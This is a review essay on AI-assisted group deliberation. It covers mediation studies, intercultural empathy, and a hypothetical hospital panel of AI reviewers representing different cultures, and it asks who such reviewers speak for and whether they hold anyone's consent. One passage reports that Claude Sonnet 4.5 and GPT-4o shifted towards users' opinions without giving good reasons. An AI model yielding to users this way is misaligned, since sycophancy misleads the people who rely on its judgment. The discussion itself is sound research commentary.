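This is the best evidence that an AI can help people with different values find wording they all accept. It isn't evidence that AIs can reach agreement on people's behalf, because people wrote the opinions and approved the results. The participants all lived in one country. People from the five countries might all endorse a statement that doctors should learn early how each patient wants to receive bad news, and still disagree about what to do for a patient who never answered. The system also doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it could turn ill-informed or harmful opinions into an ill-informed or harmful statement, and they screened their questions to reduce that risk.

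Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment across several countries, and the closest study is less encouraging. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails for Latin American participants* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people discussed issues directly with an AI. Only the Americans gained empathy for the other culture, a difference the study links to how unequally the AI represents the two cultures. The mediator's predictions could have a similar weakness. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so the simulated election could miscount their votes.

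AI may also help before people meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), Americans thought an issue through with a chatbot that didn't push them in any direction, then discussed it in groups of three. Across 391 groups, discussions were modestly better than when people hadn't reflected first (by 0.31 standard deviations) or had reflected alone (by 0.27). The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed.

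### Keeping the disagreement visible

Some critics think common ground is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and adds that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents what they said. A statement that everybody endorses can hide differences in how they understand it.

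*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* proposes three habits that would keep such differences visible. An AI should state the limits of its own view, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only for a reason it can name. In a small test on contested moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to shift towards the user's opinion without giving good reasons. People will also disagree about which reasons are good, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

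The panel could make the third habit a rule. A patient-first reviewer that dropped its objection would have to cite a new fact or argument. Otherwise, the hospital would treat the change as conformity and count the original verdict.

Knowing people's reasons also helps in finding new options. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking records what someone prefers but not why. If the family-first reviewers mainly fear that patients will hear terrible news alone, doctors could tell the patient with a relative in the room. If they believe the decision belongs to the family, that offer won't help, and the panel should report that the disagreement remains.

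### Whose consent?

None of these arrangements determines who the five reviewers should be. Xu and colleagues chose their five countries for an experiment, but a panel with real power would need a better reason for its membership. In the bedside case, replacing one family-first culture with a patient-first one would reverse the majority. A proportional rule would then guarantee six decisions to the patient-first side, and a veto would pass to different people.

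Who chooses each culture's AI matters as much. If the hospital appoints the Nigerian reviewer, Nigerians have no say in it. If the Nigerian government does, the reviewer may defend the government against its citizens. If a company supplies the model, an update could suddenly change the Nigerian vote even though no Nigerian has changed their mind.

A reviewer that perfectly predicts a country's opinions would still not have the consent of that country's people. People consent when they authorise someone to act for them and can withdraw that authority, and a prediction involves neither. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly distinguish guidance that users have agreed to from goals that experts set for them. *Habermolt* describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for individual users, which at least lets people choose to take part. Its makers say the problems of delegating in this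 way are still poorly understood.

There is also reason to doubt that AIs would reason like the people they represent. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?*, describes a study comparing 60 language models with 190 people from citizens' deliberations, and warns that a plausible answer may rest on poor arguments. Many people may also not want AI's help. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed Germans about such uses of AI, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the 1,850 participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI facilitated it. However, they were judging a description rather than a system they had used.

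A community could have real authority over its reviewer if a body it trusts appointed the reviewer, published the reviewer's verdicts and reasons, and could overrule or replace it. That body might be an elected council or a patients' association. Minorities such as the Māori would need a way to claim a reviewer of their own, and patients would need somewhere to appeal. These powers would have to come from institutions that people already accept, because the panel can't make itself legitimate by voting. Where no such institution exists, the hospital can still use the reviewers to find false reports, but it should treat their votes on contested cases as advice.
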